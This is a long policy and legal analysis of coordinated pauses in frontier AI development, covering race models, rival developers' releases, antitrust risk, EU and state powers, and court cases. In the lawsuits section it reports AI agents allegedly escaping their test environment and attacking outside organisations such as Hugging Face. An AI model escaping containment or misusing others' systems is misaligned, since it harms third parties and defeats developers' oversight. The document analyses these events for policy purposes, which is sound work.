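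In Fudenberg and Koh's analysis, a model that is already ahead of safety research keeps creating risk while training is halted, until the research catches up. But the analysis makes large simplifications. It assumes that safety research advances at the same pace whatever the firms spend on it, although one of the main arguments for slowing down is that companies could move staff to safety. It also includes only two firms, which care about a disaster only because it would end their profits.

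### Four outcomes for two rival states

*Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues, 2026) examines when two states would each choose to halt work on superintelligence, meaning AI that greatly exceeds people at nearly all economically relevant tasks. A state that races moves faster but accepts a 15 per cent chance of losing control of the system if it wins. Whether the states choose to halt depends on how far ahead one of them is, how much more the winner gains than the loser, how uncertain the technology is, and how bad a loss of control would be. The paper measures the harm from losing control against the value of winning safely, which it sets at 1.

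The table applies their formulas to a winner-take-all contest with low technological uncertainty. "Well ahead" means the leader would have an 88 per cent chance of winning if both states made the same choice.

| Outcome | What happens | Cost of losing control, equal states | Cost of losing control, one state well ahead |
|---|---|---|---|
| Preemption | Both race | Below 1.6 | Below 1.4 |
| Trust | Each pauses only if it expects the other to | 1.6 to 8.9 | Does not occur |
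| Subversion | The leader pauses and the laggard races | Does not occur | 1.4 to 3.6 |
| Safe Harmony | Both pause | Above 8.9 | Above 3.6 |

Evenly matched rivals find it hardest to pause because speed matters most to them. If one pauses and the other races, the racer's chance of winning rises from 50 to 82 per cent. A state that doubts its rival will pause may therefore race even if it believes that losing control would be five times as bad as winning would be good. The leading American developers are also closely matched, so if the same reasoning applies to companies, their willingness to pause depends heavily on whether they can verify each other's conduct.

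The thresholds fall if the loser keeps more of the value. If the loser kept 30 per cent, equal states would reach the Trust outcome at a cost of 0.8 instead of 1.6. A smaller perceived danger raises the thresholds, and a 5 per cent chance of losing control, instead of 15, would move the 1.6 to 2.9. Roussel and colleagues base their 15 per cent on several surveys of researchers, and say that median forecasts for human extinction are often nearer 5 per cent.

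The preprint, which has not been peer reviewed, is more useful for showing which beliefs matter than for predicting what a government will do. In its model, each state chooses only once, so neither can retaliate, and the contest ends as soon as one succeeds. Two of the seven authors hold positions at the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns for a ban on superintelligence. That is a reason to check the formulas, and they do follow from the assumptions.

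### What rivals did in autumn 2026

While Anthropic was delaying its next training run, Google kept releasing models. Freedom Bunker's *Skynet With A Press Office* (2026), a post sceptical of Amodei's plan, counts four Gemini 4 frontier models between mid-October and November 18. Google says the last of these, Gemini 4 Neon, ranks first on an index of coding agents. In September, Google's Logan Kilpatrick said the company was seeing "early signs of recursive self-improvement", the development Amodei most wants to slow.

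Google did not break an agreement, because it had never promised to wait. Its releases also provide little evidence of how far the delay set Anthropic back. Postponing pretraining in November affects models that would have come out months later, so any setback should become visible in 2027.

The companies that were holding back stayed in the market. Anthropic and OpenAI both kept releasing advanced models, according to Actualno's *Страх от загуба на контрол*, including Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2 in November. UA.News' *A six-week pause and a “cap” on superintelligence* (2026) reports that Anthropic also continued smaller-scale research during the delay, which Amodei admitted would make up some of the lost time.

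The restraint moved dozens of Anthropic engineers from making models more capable to safety, security and monitoring, and more than 100 other employees were following them. Altman said in September that safety cases and monitoring have "significant costs" and would slow progress, though he thought this well worth it, according to ABC News' *Divisions emerge in the tech industry* (2026). The autumn's events show that developers will accept some delay without a binding agreement, but not that they would take their best products off sale while a rival kept selling.

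Homeland Security News Wire's *Big AI Wants to Slow Down AI Research* argued in September that the stock market would make restraint harder, because Anthropic and OpenAI were competing for dominance ahead of share listings that could raise tens or hundreds of billions of dollars. It cited the precedent of Boeing, which hid the limitations of its 737 Max aircraft under pressure to catch up with Airbus, leading to deaths.

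Anthropic listed on the Nasdaq on November 19 and raised $81.3 billion, the largest amount in history according to UA.News. It had repeatedly warned investors that it would have to balance safety against its commercial interests. Eleven days after the listing, Amodei announced the training delay. The shares had dipped below their $83 listing price the week before, but rose about 8 per cent to $98.85 in early trading on the news, according to a Reuters report relayed in Parekh's *AI: Dario’s ‘Pacing 2.0’* (2026).

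Investors evidently did not panic, but one morning's trading in a volatile new share is weak evidence. Amodei had also called for legal limits on Anthropic's rivals in the same essay, which some buyers may have liked more than the delay. A listing can also have opposing effects in the repeated game. Pressure for quarterly results lowers *D*, while $81.3 billion in new money makes a slow year easier to survive.

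### Developers outside any agreement

A halt among American companies does not stop developers who have not joined it. According to Freedom Bunker, Amodei estimates that American developers are rarely more than six to twelve months ahead of Chinese models. If Chinese developers kept up their pace, a six-week delay could use up 12 to 23 per cent of that lead. Several delays in a row would need either Chinese participation or a way to slow China down.

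Neither government welcomed the idea in September. President Trump rejected a slowdown, saying that "whoever wins AI wins", and China's state-run Global Times called the proposal an attempt to curb Chinese AI and preserve American dominance. The newsletter writer Alberto, in *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test*, concluded that a coordinated slowdown would not happen. His conclusion may have been premature, since companies can slow down in some ways without permission, as Anthropic and OpenAI then did. But a government that believes the winner takes everything is in the position where Roussel and colleagues find agreement hardest.

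Customers can also switch to open-weight models during a halt, and no developer can withdraw those models. After the July attack, Claude's safeguards blocked Hugging Face's requests for help decoding what the agents had done. Hugging Face instead used GLM, an open model from China, according to The American Conservative's *Dario Amodei's AI Cartel*. A halt on closed models could push more defenders, and some attackers, towards models that no agreement covers.

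How much this weakens the case for a halt depends on the danger. If only the most capable models can cause a certain kind of harm, weaker open models are a poor substitute, and a halt still delays that harm. If the open models are nearly as capable, a halt mostly shifts customers to them.

### Would a slowdown protect the leaders?

Critics suspect that the leading companies favour restraint because they would profit from it. The American Conservative points out that racing is expensive, and that OpenAI's costs grew faster than its revenue in the second quarter of 2026. If everyone slowed down together, the leaders could spend less on training without worrying that a more aggressive competitor would overtake them.

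The magazine compares Amodei's evaluators with the published rates of the American railways. Railway companies that wanted to keep prices up lobbied for published rates, which exposed any member offering secret discounts. The comparison is apt because inspection makes cheating easier to detect in both cases. It also shows that a group can verify compliance well without having good intentions.

Others worry that established companies would shape the rules to their own advantage. Brivael Le Pogam, co-founder of the video company Argil, argued that rules for frontier developers would let companies with large legal teams "close the club behind them", in Freedom Bunker's paraphrase. In The New Indian Express, Aditya Sinha cites the economist George Stigler's argument that industries tend to acquire regulation and run it for their own benefit. Sinha writes that requiring a certificate for every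 level of capability would freeze the companies' ranking as it stood on the day the rules took effect.

Amodei wants the law to cover frontier companies and exempt smaller ones, according to Diario TI's *Amodei pide leyes para frenar la IA de frontera*. This helps a startup that is far behind but does less for one that is about to catch up, which is the competitor the leaders have most reason to fear.

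Whether an agreement protects the leading company depends on what it limits. In Fudenberg and Koh's version of pacing, the leader waits near the safety limit while the follower catches up, so the leader gives up its advantage. A ceiling on capability would work this way. A limit on every company's rate of improvement would instead preserve the existing order, as Sinha fears. Companies that want to show they are not protecting themselves from competition should therefore prefer ceilings.

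The opponents of coordination have interests too, and some of them are large, established companies. According to Sinha, the heads of Meta, Nvidia and SpaceXAI called the president in August to stop an earlier plan for a self-regulatory body, arguing that it would entrench the top three developers. Sinha also doubts that Anthropic has captured the government, because the Pentagon blacklisted it in March. This argument is weaker, since a company can be in a dispute with one department and still benefit from rules that another department writes.

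His strongest point is that companies will take too many risks when others bear the losses, even if every company is honest. OpenAI's agents attacked outsiders, whose losses no customer had a reason to count. This weakens some executives' argument that the market will punish careless developers because customers will abandon badly behaved agents.

The critics are right that a workable agreement has to be profitable for its members. Compliance is profitable only if *c* is well above *r*, and Amodei himself promised that coordinated pacing would give developers time for safety "without sacrificing commercial advantage". Since a cartel is also profitable for its members, what distinguishes a safety agreement is what the companies agree to do. The public gets something in return if they agree to test models for longer, but not if they agree on prices or divide up customers.

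### Making a breach expensive

Askell and colleagues compare two American attempts at self-regulation. The Institute of Nuclear Power Operations inspects nuclear plants and spreads good practice among them, while the chemical industry had a programme called Responsible Care. Observers generally consider the nuclear scheme more successful. A likely reason is its agreement with a government regulator, which can monitor it and impose real sanctions. AI developers would need an equivalent, and could obtain part of it by contract.

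**Matching commitments** bind a company only once others have joined, which addresses the fear of stopping alone. Anthropic's conditional offer of a pause in June took this form. The company cited agreements on intermediate-range missiles as a loose model, according to Scientific American, although the best-known of those agreements ended after one side accused the other of cheating.

The condition in a matching commitment has to be something outsiders can check. In 2018 OpenAI promised that if a safety-conscious project came close to human-level general AI before it did, it would stop competing with that project and start assisting it. Nobody outside OpenAI could decide when a project was close enough or careful enough, so no rival could rely on the promise. A better version would name the companies that have to sign and take effect on the day an evaluator confirms that all of them have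 signed. It could start with three or four developers, so that a refusal by another company would not block it. But a matching commitment only gets an agreement started, and each member still has the same temptation to cheat once the agreement is in force.

**Deposits** address that temptation directly. Each company pays money to an independent holder and loses it if the auditor confirms a breach. With a deposit *F*, compliance pays if

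*D* × *q* × [(*c* − *r*)/(1 − *D*) + *F*] ≥ *d* − *c*

In the earlier example, nothing could deter a developer with *D* = 0.5 without a deposit. If the others detect half of all breaches, a deposit of 8 would deter it, a little under three months of its profit when everyone complies. With perfect detection, a deposit of 2 would be enough. Deposits are therefore most useful for impatient companies, which care little about losing future cooperation but would notice losing cash.

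Deposits make false alarms more expensive. With a 5 per cent false-alarm rate, a deposit of 8 would cost an innocent developer 0.4 a month on average, or 13 per cent of its profit. Forfeited deposits should not go to the other members, because they would then gain by accusing a competitor. Since the profit from a breach may be enormous, rich companies could treat a fixed deposit as a fee worth paying. No AI developer is known to have put up a deposit of this kind, so these figures only illustrate how one might work.

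**Purchasing conditions** would require developers to be in good standing under the agreement before they could sell to governments or large companies. These conditions lower *r* only for the offender, and customers can apply them without new technology. They work only if customers can do without the offender's product. The US government relies on the developers for sensitive work. According to the Council on Foreign Relations' *Why Anthropic Is Sounding the Alarm on the Next Generation of AI*, Anthropic had reportedly placed about six engineers with the National Security Agency for offensive cyber operations. A government that relies on a developer in this way may hesitate to suspend it.

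A large buyer can also push a company to loosen its limits, as the defence secretary did when he pressed Anthropic to relax its usage rules. Purchasing conditions would therefore need to refer to the auditor's finding, so that a buyer could not use them to punish a company for keeping a limit.

Cutting off computing power would be the most severe penalty. A cloud company could stop renting machines to a developer that broke the limits, which would slow the developer's training as well as its sales. It could leave the developer enough capacity for safety work to repair the fault. But the threat is much stronger against a developer that rents its computers than against one like Google, which owns a cloud business. This imbalance would make the agreement harder to negotiate.

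For countries outside an agreement, Amodei relies on supply controls. According to The Indian Express' *Anthropic co-founder’s 3 steps to pace AI development*, he supports restricting sales of advanced chips and chipmaking equipment to China, along with measures against stealing models or training on their outputs without permission. He would also limit China's remote access to data centres. Mowshowitz notes in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* that Amodei backs three bills in Congress for this purpose.

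Sinha objects that this is a plan for the Subversion outcome, in which the leader pauses and the laggard does not. He argues that the laggard in the preprint stops when it comes to fear a catastrophe more, not when it has fewer chips. The formulas support him, because a wider gap makes the laggard slightly less willing to pause. But he leaves out that chip controls could make a holdout less dangerous even if it never stopped. By the same formulas, doubling the lead in the table's example would cut the laggard's chance of winning against a paused leader from 38 to 8 per cent.

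Export controls on chips would be more persuasive if they depended on a country's conduct. Controls that stay the same whether or not a country accepts a limit give it no reason to accept one. The United States could offer to relax some controls in return for verified restraint. But this would give up part of the lead that makes a slowdown tolerable to Washington, and chips already delivered would be hard to take back after a breach.

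## What the law forbids and what governments can order

A safety agreement between rival developers works much like a cartel, so US competition law may treat it as one, even if the pause would make the public safer. A government order largely removes this risk, because a company that obeys a legal command has not conspired with its competitors. But in late 2026 few authorities had clear power to issue one.

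### How American courts judge agreements between competitors

Section 1 of the Sherman Act, the American cartel law of 1890, forbids agreements "in restraint of trade". Almost every contract restrains somebody's trade, so courts prohibit only unreasonable restraints.

Some agreements are illegal per se, which means a court condemns them without asking whether they did any good. Agreements between competitors to fix prices, divide up customers or limit output usually fall into this group. Courts judge most other agreements under the rule of reason. The plaintiff must first show substantial harm to competition. The defendants can then point to a benefit for competition, such as a better product, and the plaintiff can reply that a less restrictive arrangement would have achieved the same benefit.

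The law firm Holland & Knight thinks the choice between these tests would decide whether an agreement to slow AI development survives. Private plaintiffs who win can collect three times their losses. In an invented example, ten million subscribers pay $20 a month, and a joint pause makes their subscriptions worth 5 per cent less for six months. They lose $60 million, and if they win in court, they can collect $180 million. Felstead adds that state attorneys general can sue even if the federal authorities decide not to.

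A pause is, on its face, a limit on output. The Supreme Court has occasionally spared such limits from per se treatment, as in *NCAA v. Board of Regents* (1984). The NCAA, which runs most American college sport, had restricted how many football games its members could show on television. The Court applied the rule of reason because colleges cannot offer a sports competition without agreeing on some rules. It still found the television plan unlawful, because the plan raised prices and reduced the number of games on offer without making the contests more even. AI developers would find it hard to get even rule-of-reason review, because each of them can sell a model without agreeing on anything with its rivals.

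Safety is also a weak defence. In *National Society of Professional Engineers v. United States* (1978), an engineers' association had forbidden its members to compete on price, arguing that cheap engineering would endanger the public. The Court replied that Congress had already decided in favour of competition, so defendants cannot argue that competition itself is dangerous. Felstead suggests that judges might be more lenient about AI because its worst risks are catastrophic and fall mostly on people who never bought the product. That is possible, but the second reason applies to engineering too, since a collapsing bridge also kills people who never hired the engineer.

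Good motives did not protect the boycott in *FTC v. Superior Court Trial Lawyers Association* (1990) either. About a hundred lawyers in Washington, DC, who represented poor defendants for very low fees, agreed to take no new cases until the city paid them more. The city gave in, and many people thought the cause was just, but the Court held the boycott illegal per se. One real difference is that developers who stopped together for safety would not be seeking higher fees. But if they stopped together to force Congress to pass a law, their conduct would look uncomfortably similar to the lawyers' boycott.

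Authorities have also acted against agreements to hold back technology. In 1969 the US Justice Department sued the large American car makers for allegedly agreeing not to compete in developing pollution controls, and the companies settled. In 2021 the European Commission fined Volkswagen and BMW €875 million because they had agreed with Daimler not to clean diesel exhaust better than the law required. Both cases concerned technology that would have protected the public, whereas a pause would hold back dangerous technology. A court might accept that distinction, but it would have to consider the purpose of the agreement, which the per se rule discourages.

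### From a lone pause to a formal agreement

The legal risk depends on how much the companies promise each other. The table adds two arrangements, the conditional public offer and shared safety research, to Felstead's grading of pause designs.

| Design | Who promises what | Antitrust risk |
|---|---|---|
| A company pauses alone | Nobody promises a rival anything | Very low |
| Developers share safety research | Each sets its own timetable | Low, if they keep prices and release plans out of it |
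| A company offers publicly to pause if others do | Nothing, until a rival accepts | Moderate, and higher once somebody accepts |
| Each developer signs a separate contract with a common auditor | Each promises the auditor to stop when the auditor says so | Substantial, though easier to defend than a direct agreement |
| Developers sign a formal agreement to stop | Each promises the others | High, with a danger of per se treatment |

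Anthropic's six-week training delay belongs in the first row, but an agreement among Anthropic, Google and OpenAI to delay training for the same six weeks would belong in the last row.

A conditional offer carries legal risk even if no rival accepts it, because the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), one of the two federal competition authorities, can act against an invitation to collude. In 2006 the FTC settled such a case against Valassis, a publisher of advertising inserts, over remarks about pricing during a conference call with investors. A public offer to slow down for safety is much easier to defend than a hint about prices, but if a company names the rivals it is waiting for and the terms it wants, a plaintiff could use that statement as evidence.

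A court may still find an agreement among developers who each sign a separate contract with an auditor. In *Interstate Circuit v. United States* (1939), a cinema chain sent the same letter to eight film distributors, asking each to restrict cheap showings. Every distributor could see that the others had received the letter, and each would probably have lost business by complying alone. The Supreme Court inferred that they had agreed. Under Alaga and Schuett's auditor scheme, one developer's failed test would stop its competitors' work, and every developer would know this when it signed. Felstead therefore considers the design more defensible, but not safe.

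His most important point is that the features that make a pause work would also prove that the developers had an agreement. A joint halt needs commitments, notice to the other developers, verification and a penalty for cheating. In court, the commitments would show the terms of the agreement, the notices would show that rivals had communicated, and the penalty would show that they intended the terms to bind. Developers could avoid leaving this evidence by keeping their understanding vague, but then none of them could rely on that understanding.

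Proof that competitors made an agreement does not prove that the agreement was illegal. Competitors often form lawful joint ventures, and under the rule of reason a detailed contract can help them by showing that they restricted no more than they needed to. Felstead's dilemma is therefore most acute if a court applies the per se rule. It would be much less serious if courts or Congress made clear that a narrow, temporary pause triggered by a failed test should be judged under the rule of reason.

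Holland & Knight contrasts an agreement between companies to slow capability development with an agreement to invest jointly in safety research while each company sets its own schedule. A court would view the second very differently. But joint research would not stop any company, so it can support a halt but not replace one.

### Expelling a company that broke the rules

A targeted suspension raises a separate problem because companies that jointly refuse to deal with another may be running a group boycott, which courts have sometimes condemned as per se illegal. A single developer that cuts off a customer for breaking its terms faces much less legal risk, because a company is generally free to choose whom it deals with unless it is a monopolist.

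In *Fashion Originators' Guild v. FTC* (1941), dress designers had jointly refused to supply shops that sold copies of their work. Their guild inspected the shops and ran its own tribunals to hear accusations and appeals. The Supreme Court still condemned the scheme, objecting that a private group had set itself up as a kind of government. It held that the scheme would be illegal even if the copying was unlawful. An AI agreement with auditors, hearings and an appeals panel would have a similar structure.

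Safety certification can also become a boycott. In *Radiant Burners v. Peoples Gas* (1961), a manufacturer alleged that a trade association that included its competitors had refused to approve its gas burner, and that gas companies would not supply gas for unapproved burners. The Court let the claim proceed. The planned Standards Authority for Frontier AI would face the same complaint if cloud platforms agreed to host only the developers it approved.

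Later cases are more favorable to groups that expel a member. *Northwest Wholesale Stationers v. Pacific Stationery* (1985) concerned a purchasing cooperative that had expelled an office-supply shop without a hearing. The Court said it would apply the per se rule only if the cooperative had market power or controlled something its members' competitors needed to compete.

The legal risk depends largely on what the expelled company loses. A developer could probably survive expulsion from a group that shares safety research. It might not survive if Amazon, Microsoft and Google jointly stopped renting it computers, because few other suppliers could replace them. Cutting off computers is therefore the hardest penalty to defend legally, although it is also the most effective.

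A fair procedure offers limited legal protection. In *Silver v. New York Stock Exchange* (1963), the exchange had made its members remove their direct telephone lines to two Texas securities dealers and refused to say why. The Court accepted that the exchange's role in policing its members under federal law could justify some restrictions, but not one imposed without notice, reasons or a chance to reply. *Northwest Wholesale* later limited this requirement to cases in which a statute authorises self-regulation. Without such a statute, whether the group held a hearing does not affect whether a boycott or expulsion is legal.

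Procedure is still useful as evidence of motive. If competitors expel a rival overnight without explanation, a court may suspect that they wanted its customers. Written charges, an independent finding of fact and a time limit make a safety motive more believable.

A safer design would follow the browser makers, which each decide independently whether to trust a certificate authority. An auditor could publish its finding that a developer had broken a limit, and each cloud platform could then apply its own terms of service without consulting the others. This would lower the legal risk, but some platforms might decide to do nothing.

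### The class action over pacing

On September 18, 2026, four people who pay for ChatGPT, Claude, Grok or Gemini filed a proposed class action against Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google in a federal court in Northern California. Huamani (2026), in *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement*, reports their claim that the companies agreed to slow AI development, mostly on September 12, when the chiefs of the other three companies publicly endorsed Amodei's essay within hours. The plaintiffs trace the coordination to "Pacing the Frontier", the July statement that senior employees of several developers signed. They say slower progress makes their subscriptions less valuable.

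The plaintiffs do not object to a company slowing down alone, or to the companies asking Congress, the White House or federal agencies for regulation, according to Associated Press' *Lawsuit claims Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google violated antitrust laws* (2026). This strengthens their case because, under the rule of reason, they could argue that both were less restrictive ways to achieve the same safety. It also avoids a conflict with the rule that competitors may jointly lobby for a law. That rule probably protects the July statement to the extent that it was a request to the government.

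The claim is weakest on whether there was an agreement. Since *Bell Atlantic v. Twombly* (2007), a plaintiff has needed facts that suggest an agreement, because companies often behave alike without one. The executives praised the same idea in their posts, but they set no common limit, date or penalty. The plaintiffs also have to show a loss, which is difficult because Google released four frontier models in the two months after the suit. However, OpenAI said it had been working with Google and Anthropic for weeks, which gives the plaintiffs a reason to ask for the records of those talks.

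The court's known decisions so far concern procedure. Koenig (2026), in *AI Users Say SpaceXAI Can't Split, Arbitrate Slowdown Suit*, reported that SpaceXAI tried to separate its part of the case and send it to arbitration, which the plaintiffs opposed in October. Mathur-Ashton (2026), in *SpaceXAI Can't Sever Claims In AI Antitrust Class Action*, reported on November 16 that the judge had refused to separate the company from the case. That ruling does not settle whether the companies agreed to anything. But even a weak case can discourage companies from negotiating a real agreement, since the plaintiffs' lawyers might see any draft.

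### Do companies have to wait for an exemption?

Amodei wrote that some useful forms of coordination would need government support, possibly including antitrust waivers. Altman replied that OpenAI welcomed federal rules but did not need to wait for "an antitrust exemption or legislation" before starting, as quoted in Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI, and Google face antitrust lawsuit*.

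Altman is right about the steps a company can take alone. OpenAI can admit evaluators, delay a training run or hold back a model without asking a competitor. Holland & Knight notes that embedded evaluators, the first step of Amodei's plan, require no coordination between competitors. Amodei is right about a joint halt and about common limits on computing power, the design of training runs or the use of AI to improve AI, because all of these restrict how rivals compete.

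The existing protections are narrow. The National Cooperative Research and Production Act requires courts to judge research joint ventures under the rule of reason, and ventures that notify the authorities owe only single damages, not triple, if they lose. In the subscribers' example above, that would reduce the damages from $180 million to $60 million. But the Act excludes most agreements that restrict what members sell. It also excludes agreements that limit members' other research, unless the limit is needed to protect confidential information. The Act could therefore cover a joint laboratory for testing models, but almost certainly not a promise to stop training them.

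A 2004 amendment gives similar protection to organisations that set standards, provided they are open, balance the interests involved and allow appeals. This might suit the Standards Authority, but it would protect only the organisation, not the companies taking part in it.

Informal government approval gives companies little protection from antitrust law. In *United States v. Socony-Vacuum Oil* (1940), oil companies argued that officials had known about and tolerated their joint purchases of surplus petrol. The Supreme Court held that this gave them no immunity, because Congress had not authorised the officials to grant any. The White House Accord therefore does not give its signatories an antitrust exemption, though a judge might treat safety meetings more leniently if the government had openly encouraged them.

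The Defense Production Act comes closer to Amodei's waiver. It lets the president sponsor voluntary agreements between competitors in response to a threat to national defence, and companies that follow an approved agreement can cite it as a defence against antitrust claims. The government used it in 2020 to coordinate medical supplies during the pandemic. The attorney general must find that no arrangement less harmful to competition would serve the purpose. A narrowly drafted agreement to halt might pass that test, but President Trump would have to be willing to sponsor it, and he has rejected a slowdown.

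The federal authorities could also clarify how they would treat a pause. The Justice Department and the FTC withdrew their general guidelines on collaboration between competitors in December 2024, and have since opened a joint public inquiry into new guidance. Felstead reports that several submissions asked them to protect cooperation on AI safety. He wants the agencies to specify in the guidance when a pause would come under the rule of reason. This would reassure companies about federal enforcement, but guidelines do not bind courts, state attorneys general or private plaintiffs, and the current lawsuits come from private plaintiffs.

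Felstead thinks a statute would be the cleanest solution. If the law required every developer to stop at a given threshold, each would be obeying the law and wouldn't need a promise from the others.

### What the European Commission can order

The European Union already has a law of this kind for models on its market. On August 2, 2026, the European Commission gained the power to enforce the AI Act's rules for general-purpose models, which can perform many different tasks. The Commission can demand documents, evaluate a model itself or appoint independent experts to do so. A panel of scientists can alert it to a possible danger.

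Article 93 of the Act then allows the Commission to require the developer to do any of the following:

- comply with its duties under the Act;
- reduce a risk, if an evaluation has raised serious and substantiated concern about a systemic risk in the EU;
- restrict the model's availability, withdraw it from the market or recall it.

The Commission may first hold a structured dialogue with the developer. If the developer offers commitments, the Commission can make them legally binding. Amodei's proposed test, or the restart cases OpenAI now writes for itself, could become enforceable this way. A developer that ignores the Commission's demands risks a fine of up to 3 per cent of its worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. For a company with turnover of €50 billion, the maximum would be €1.5 billion.

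A developer normally has at least ten working days to respond before the Commission acts, but the Commission can move sooner in urgent cases. That is far better protection than Anthropic received over Claude Fable 5 in June. But the wait may be too long during an attack unless officials are willing to use the exception.

The Act's main gap is that it does not apply to a company's internal research, testing and development before a model reaches the market, although a developer that does sell the model can have duties covering how it prepared the model for release. OpenAI never intended to sell the prototype behind the Hugging Face attack, so there would have been nothing to recall. The Commission also cannot recall downloaded open weights, and it has no authority over sales outside the EU, so a developer could keep offering a model in the United States after the Commission withdrew it because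 of a flaw.

These powers also apply to one developer at a time. To stop several similar models, the Commission would need grounds for acting against each. That would be slower than an automatic collective halt, but no developer would need to promise its competitors anything.

### What state laws allow

California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, is mainly a transparency law. Large developers must publish and follow a safety framework, and they must report critical safety incidents to the state's Office of Emergency Services within 15 days, or within 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury. They must also send the office summaries of their assessments of catastrophic risk from internal use of their models. The attorney general can seek up to $1 million per violation. But SB 53 does not let any official approve a model before release or order its withdrawal.

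An earlier bill, SB 1047, would have gone further by requiring developers to be able to shut a model down fully and prohibiting them from releasing one that posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it in September 2024.

New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect on January 1, 2027, resembles SB 53 but gives developers only 72 hours to report a safety incident. It creates an oversight office in the state's Department of Financial Services and allows fines of up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones. Neither law sets up a licensing system. Both states can punish a developer for hiding an incident or ignoring its own framework, but a developer that reports everything promptly can keep the model running.

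Since August 2025, Illinois has prohibited anyone from offering therapy through AI in place of a licensed professional, and the state can fine offenders up to $10,000 per violation. A ban on a particular use can take a product off the market, but it does not restrict the underlying model, so it would not help against agents that escape from a test.

### Can a court order a halt?

General laws give judges powers that the state AI statutes do not. On November 16, 2026, California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, sued OpenAI in San Francisco over the Hugging Face attack. His office's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* relies on the state's Unfair Competition Law, which covers unlawful, unfair or deceptive business practices in general, and on public nuisance, an old doctrine covering conduct that harms a whole community.

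The state alleges that OpenAI knowingly tested dangerous models in an environment they could escape from, after deliberately removing the protections it builds into its public models. According to the complaint, in the weeks before the attack the company ignored or missed signs that its agents had escaped and were misusing other organisations' resources. Bonta also argues that OpenAI's public assurances of strict control were deceptive. His office says the full extent of the problem is unknown because OpenAI has not answered its detailed questions (Los Angeles Times, *California sues OpenAI, alleges it endangered the public*, 2026).

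OpenAI objects that the suit singles it out over a challenge every major developer has identified. In the Associated Press' *California Sues OpenAI, Seeking Court-Ordered Changes After the Hugging Face Hack* (2026), a spokesman points to the technical and independent reports OpenAI has published and the safeguards it has strengthened. The objection has some basis, since models from Anthropic, Google and Meta also broke into outside systems, but it does not address the allegation that OpenAI missed warnings before the attack.

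The figure of 80 incidents in Bonta's announcement came from OpenAI. International Business Times UK's *California Sues OpenAI as 'Public Nuisance' Over Alleged Safety Failures* explains that it counts the times the company told his office it had lost control of agents during testing, not confirmed attacks. The state wants $2,500 from each defendant for every violation. If each incident counted as one violation, the two named defendants would together owe $400,000, a small sum for OpenAI. The court might count violations differently and find many more.

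The other remedies could matter much more. Bonta wants the court to order changes in how OpenAI works and to take away any profits from unlawful practices. For example, an order could forbid certain tests until an outside expert had approved the testing environment. That would be a targeted suspension with a restart condition, and the expert, not OpenAI, would decide whether the condition had been met. No court has yet ruled on any of the claims.

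Other plaintiffs want broader halts. In September, Florida asked a judge to bar OpenAI from developing new models without outside oversight, and the request was still pending in November, according to Hindustan Times' *Nonprofit groups sue OpenAI, Google, Anthropic, Meta and SpaceX's AI division*. Eight states that sued OpenAI in October want a court to bar the company from developing self-improving models unless it can ensure that the models share human values.

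On November 12, four nonprofit groups asked a San Francisco court to stop OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and SpaceXAI from developing or deploying new models, while leaving existing products alone, according to Tom's Guide's *A lawsuit could force OpenAI, Anthropic and Google to stop building*. If the groups won, it would be the first collective halt of rival developers. Four of the five companies are also defending a case in another court that accuses them of agreeing to slow down.

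Such a broad order seems unlikely. The plaintiffs cite the companies' own warnings about human extinction, but a judge would have to base a ban on all new models, including untested ones, on past break-ins at particular companies. The California suit has a better chance because it makes a narrower request, backed by detailed facts about one defendant. Litigation is slow in either case, and by the time Bonta filed, four months after the attack, OpenAI had stopped and restarted its training twice.

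### Amodei's five principles

Congress could give a federal agency the powers that the states lack. Axios' *Anthropic CEO says government should block dangerous AI* (2026) reported that Amodei called in June for mandatory tests for cyber and biological risks, loss of control and automated research. He also wanted the government to be able to block the deployment of dangerous models. His November essay extends the proposal to training and internal use.

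Mynavi News' *Anthropic、次期AIモデルの事前学習を6週間以上延期 CEOが規制の5原則を提唱* (2026) sets out his five principles for companies at or near the frontier:

1. Developers assess the risks before they release a model, when they begin training a new frontier model and when they start using it internally. They also disclose serious incidents.
2. The government, or outsiders it has authorised, tests and audits the models. If a model poses an unacceptable risk to society, the authorities can block its release, training or internal use through a clear procedure.
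3. Independent evaluators get access close to an employee's.
4. Developers wait before using a much more capable model to improve its successors.
5. Models that reach a given level of capability must meet matching safety and security standards, or the authorities can stop their training or deployment.

The second and fifth principles give officials different powers to halt a deployment. Under the second, officials judge how dangerous a model is, so they can respond to a risk nobody foresaw. Under the fifth, they check whether the model meets an existing standard, which is more predictable for the company and easier for a court to review. A good law would probably need both powers, with the broader one reserved for short emergency orders.

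Extending the power to training and internal use is the most important change since June. The extended power could have covered the prototype that attacked Hugging Face, which Europe's recall power could not have done. The change is also the most intrusive, because officials would decide what a company may do on its own computers before it has sold anything.

According to InfoCom, Amodei argues that voluntary promises are not enough because a single company that breaks them can endanger the public. He would also keep the existing liability rules, so a company that obeyed the new law could still owe damages for carelessness. Mowshowitz strongly agrees, but adds that liability alone is not enough because the companies' incentives do not match the public's. A very large catastrophe could cost more than any developer could pay, and a company that expects to go bankrupt anyway has no reason to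 care how much more it would owe.

### Should a regulator have that power?

Brivael Le Pogam, a start-up founder who fears that incumbents will write the rules, considers the regulator the plan's single point of failure. Freedom Bunker relays his complaint that Amodei spends pages on making AI trustworthy and none on the officials who could switch it off. Le Pogam overlooks Amodei's call for a clear procedure, but his complaint is a fair warning about how officials might use the power. The Pentagon pressured Anthropic over its usage rules a few months before the government took Fable 5 offline. Even if the two events were unrelated, an administration with a general power to block models could use it to punish a company it disliked.

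Anthropic's June proposal warned against "overly broad or heavy-handed regulatory power". Congress could reduce that danger by requiring written reasons, limiting emergency orders to a few days and letting companies appeal quickly to a court. It could also give the decision to an agency whose head the president cannot easily dismiss, though the Supreme Court has grown more hostile to that kind of independence.

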